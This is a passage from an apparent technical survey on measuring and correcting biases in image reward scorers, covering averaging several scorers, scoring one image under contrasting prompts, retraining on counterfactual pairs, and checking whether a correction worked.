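The average came close to the better of HPSv2 and PickScore for both generators, which is useful when a developer doesn't know in advance which scorer will suit a generator. On BrushNet, however, its ratings for brightness, composition and colour were much closer to HPSv2's, only about a fifth to a quarter of the way to PickScore's. This may be because most of the nine scorers have biases similar to HPSv2's.

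Averaging scorers can make a bias they share more likely to determine which image scores higher. Suppose two images are equally good, but every scorer gives one of them an extra 0.4 points for some feature, and the rest of the score gap is normal noise, independent across scorers, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single scorer then scores the image with the feature higher with probability $\Phi(0.4) \approx 0.66$. Averaging nine scorers leaves the 0.4 unchanged but cuts the standard deviation to one third, so the probability rises to $\Phi(1.2) \approx 0.88$. Real scorers make many of the same errors, so the increase would be smaller.

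Yuan and colleagues also found that their simple average still allowed reward hacking, and they developed a version that also uses the size of the gap in average rank during training. With this version, GPT-4's ratings rose from 83.1 to 83.7 for BrushNet and from 87.6 to 88.5 for FLUX.1 Fill, in a longer set of experiments than the one in the table. But it amplified the scorers' shared biases, so the team gave more weight to CLIPScore and Perception Encoder, neither of which was trained on preferences.

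Two biases cancel only if they affect the same feature. Shen and colleagues at Tencent give the example of using CLIPScore's tendency towards underexposure to offset HPSv2.1's oversaturation. Darkening an image doesn't make its colours less saturated, so the result is a compromise between two faults. Averaging PickScore and HPSv2 might balance their colour biases, but both gave blurred faces higher scores in Xu's audit, so their average would too.

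When all the available scorers miss a fault, adding one that detects it is more promising. Hong and colleagues built such a scorer, ArtifactReward, by using about 200 images with and without structural defects to refine a written instruction for a vision-language model. The model estimates the probability that an image has no defects. ArtifactReward picked the clean image in 161 of 202 test pairs, compared with 133 for ImageReward. This result may overstate its accuracy if the test pairs include images used to refine the instruction.

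The training results do not depend on those pairs. On the WISE benchmark, a generator trained with HPS alone scored 0.45 for realism. Adding an object detector to the reward raised this to 0.48, while adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.58. However, the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55 with ArtifactReward.

### Scoring one image under two prompts

A single scorer can also cancel some of its own bias. Shen and colleagues score the same image twice, with different words in front of the prompt $p$, and take the difference:

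$$r(x) = s(c_1 + p,\, x) - s(c_2 + p,\, x)$$

In one of their examples, $c_1$ is "Realistic photo" and $c_2$ is "CG Render". Anything the scorer adds for the image alone cancels, as in TextNorm, the correction by Kim and colleagues. For CLIP-like scorers, the result is $E_{\text{img}}(x) \cdot (C_1 - C_2)$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the embeddings of the two full prompts.

In the invented cube-and-sphere example, the scorer rated the wrong picture higher for the caption "a red cube on a blue sphere". Subtracting each picture's score for the swapped caption gives $0.29 - 0.27 = 0.02$ for the correct picture and $0.31 - 0.33 = -0.02$ for the wrong one, so the correct picture now ranks higher.

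The subtraction also removes legitimate visual appeal. To keep some of it, a developer can add a separate score for appeal, or use a weighted version that Shen and colleagues also propose:

$$r_k(x) = k\, s(c_1 + p,\, x) + (1 - k)\, s(c_2 + p,\, x)$$

The weights add up to 1, so the part of the score that depends only on the image remains. A larger $k$ makes the contrast between the prompts count more relative to that part, five times as much at $k = 5$ as at $k = 1$.

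Human ratings suggest that the contrast can change what a scorer rewards. When Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev using HPSv2.1 with the contrast, its share of excellent ratings for realism rose to 38.9%. The same training method without the contrast reached 5.9%, below the untrained generator. However, they chose words that ask for realism, so the result shows that a developer can steer the scorer towards a chosen quality, not that its other biases disappeared. The contrast can also introduce new biases, such as a preference for muted colours if the scorer associates them with "Realistic photo".

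The method works poorly with words the scorer has not learned well. "Painting" was the most common style word in HPSv2's training data and gave the best results. "Cyberpunk" was much rarer, and training with it produced grid-like artefacts. Combining a rare word with a common one helped, as in "Renaissance-style" with "oil painting". Contrasting "left of" with "right of" would probably fail for PickScore and HPSv2, since both are no better than chance at distinguishing positions.

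LAION-Aesthetics takes no prompt, so its score can't be corrected by varying the prompt. For such aesthetic scorers, Shen and colleagues subtract the score of a slightly noisy copy from the score of the original image. They report, based on example images, that this reduced reward hacking with a newer aesthetic predictor. The subtraction should cancel much of a preference for a colour cast, because the cast is still visible in the noisy copy. A preference for fine texture would largely remain, since noise hides the texture.

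### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Unlike the other methods, retraining changes the model's weights. It uses training pairs that separate the unwanted feature from quality. Most of the evidence on retraining comes from reward models for text.

Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs of answers that both lacked a feature such as jargon. They had a language model add the feature to the rejected answer, then trained the reward model to keep preferring the other, unchanged answer. Averaged over five features, the reward models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of text reward models, hardly changed.

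The averages don't show that retraining overcorrected for some features. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vague answers and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before retraining, the models preferred lists about as often as people did and flattery slightly less often. Retraining taught the models to penalize both features further because they always appeared in the losing answer.

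Tied pairs can teach a model to ignore a feature instead. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them as equally good, so that features such as bullet points earn nothing unless the content is relevant. For images, a developer could use an original and an edited picture under one prompt, with the loss

$$L = -h \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - h) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

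Here $\Delta$ is the paired score difference and $h$ is the share of people who prefer the edited picture. If people are evenly split, $h = 0.5$ and the correction pulls $\Delta$ towards zero. If 60% prefer slightly stronger colours, $h = 0.6$ and the correction pulls $\Delta$ towards about 0.41, which preserves the human preference.

Some of the benefit of retraining comes from the extra training itself. He and colleagues compared retraining on targeted pairs with retraining on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. On a benchmark of superficial tricks, one text reward model's score rose from 70.2% to 76.2% with ordinary data and to 78.7% with targeted pairs. Across the three models they retrained, ordinary data produced 60% to 71% of the improvement that targeted pairs did. An image experiment without this control would overstate the effect of the counterfactual pairs.

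Direct evidence for image scorers is limited. Cai and colleagues reversed a scorer's gender bias by reversing the choices in matched pairs. This shows that such pairs can have a large effect, but the experiment was designed to create biases rather than remove one. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* comes closer to removing a bias, because it randomly changes colour and brightness while training its scorer. These changes make colour a less reliable clue to the winner, but they don't teach the scorer that two versions of one picture are equally good.

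*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses counterfactual image pairs to train image classifiers, not reward models. Some of its pairs come from an editing model that changes the gender of CelebA faces. For blond people, the editing instruction had to name the hair colour to keep it from changing with the gender. A scorer trained on pairs with such side effects could learn from the unintended change. If the edited image were always ranked lower, the scorer could also learn to penalize traces left by the editing model. Passing both images through that model would reduce this risk.

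### Checking the correction

The first check is to repeat the original test on new images, preferably from a generator or editor that played no part in the correction. The feature also needs a new measurement. Suppose a network's attractiveness predictions correlate at 0.7 with human ratings, and a scorer's scores correlate at 0.33 with those predictions. If the predictions relate to the score only through the attractiveness that people see, the score's correlation with human ratings is $0.33 / 0.7 = 0.47$. Removing all correlation with the predictions would still leave a correlation of about 0.25 with human ratings, but a test that used the same network would show a correlation of zero.

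The auditor should next check features that the correction did not target. Subtracting attractiveness from the score could change the scores for images of women, older people or soft-focus portraits, so the auditor should rerun the tests for gender, age and blur. General benchmarks can miss such changes, as RewardBench did when Bharadwaj and colleagues overcorrected for lists and flattery.

The auditor also needs to compare the scorer with human choices before and after the correction, using pairs that were not used to fit the correction. If the correction fixes $f$ wrong rankings and breaks $g$ correct ones among $N$ pairs, accuracy changes by $(f - g)/N$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{f + g}/N$. With 2,000 pairs, 90 fixed and 60 broken, the gain is 1.5 percentage points with a standard error of 0.6 points.

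The expected change depends on the kind of bias.

| Held-out pairs | After correcting a prediction bias | After correcting a copied taste |
|---|---|---|
| Images alike in the feature | little change | little change |
| Images that differ in the feature | agreement with people rises | agreement with people may fall |

People tend to rank attractive faces higher, so a scorer corrected to ignore attractiveness may predict their choices less well when two faces differ in attractiveness, even if the correction worked. If its predictions get worse for pairs of equally attractive faces, the correction has made it less accurate at scoring other qualities. Mannering and colleagues report that their correction changed the scores only slightly, but even small changes can reverse the order of two similar portraits, and they did not compare the corrected scores with people's choices.
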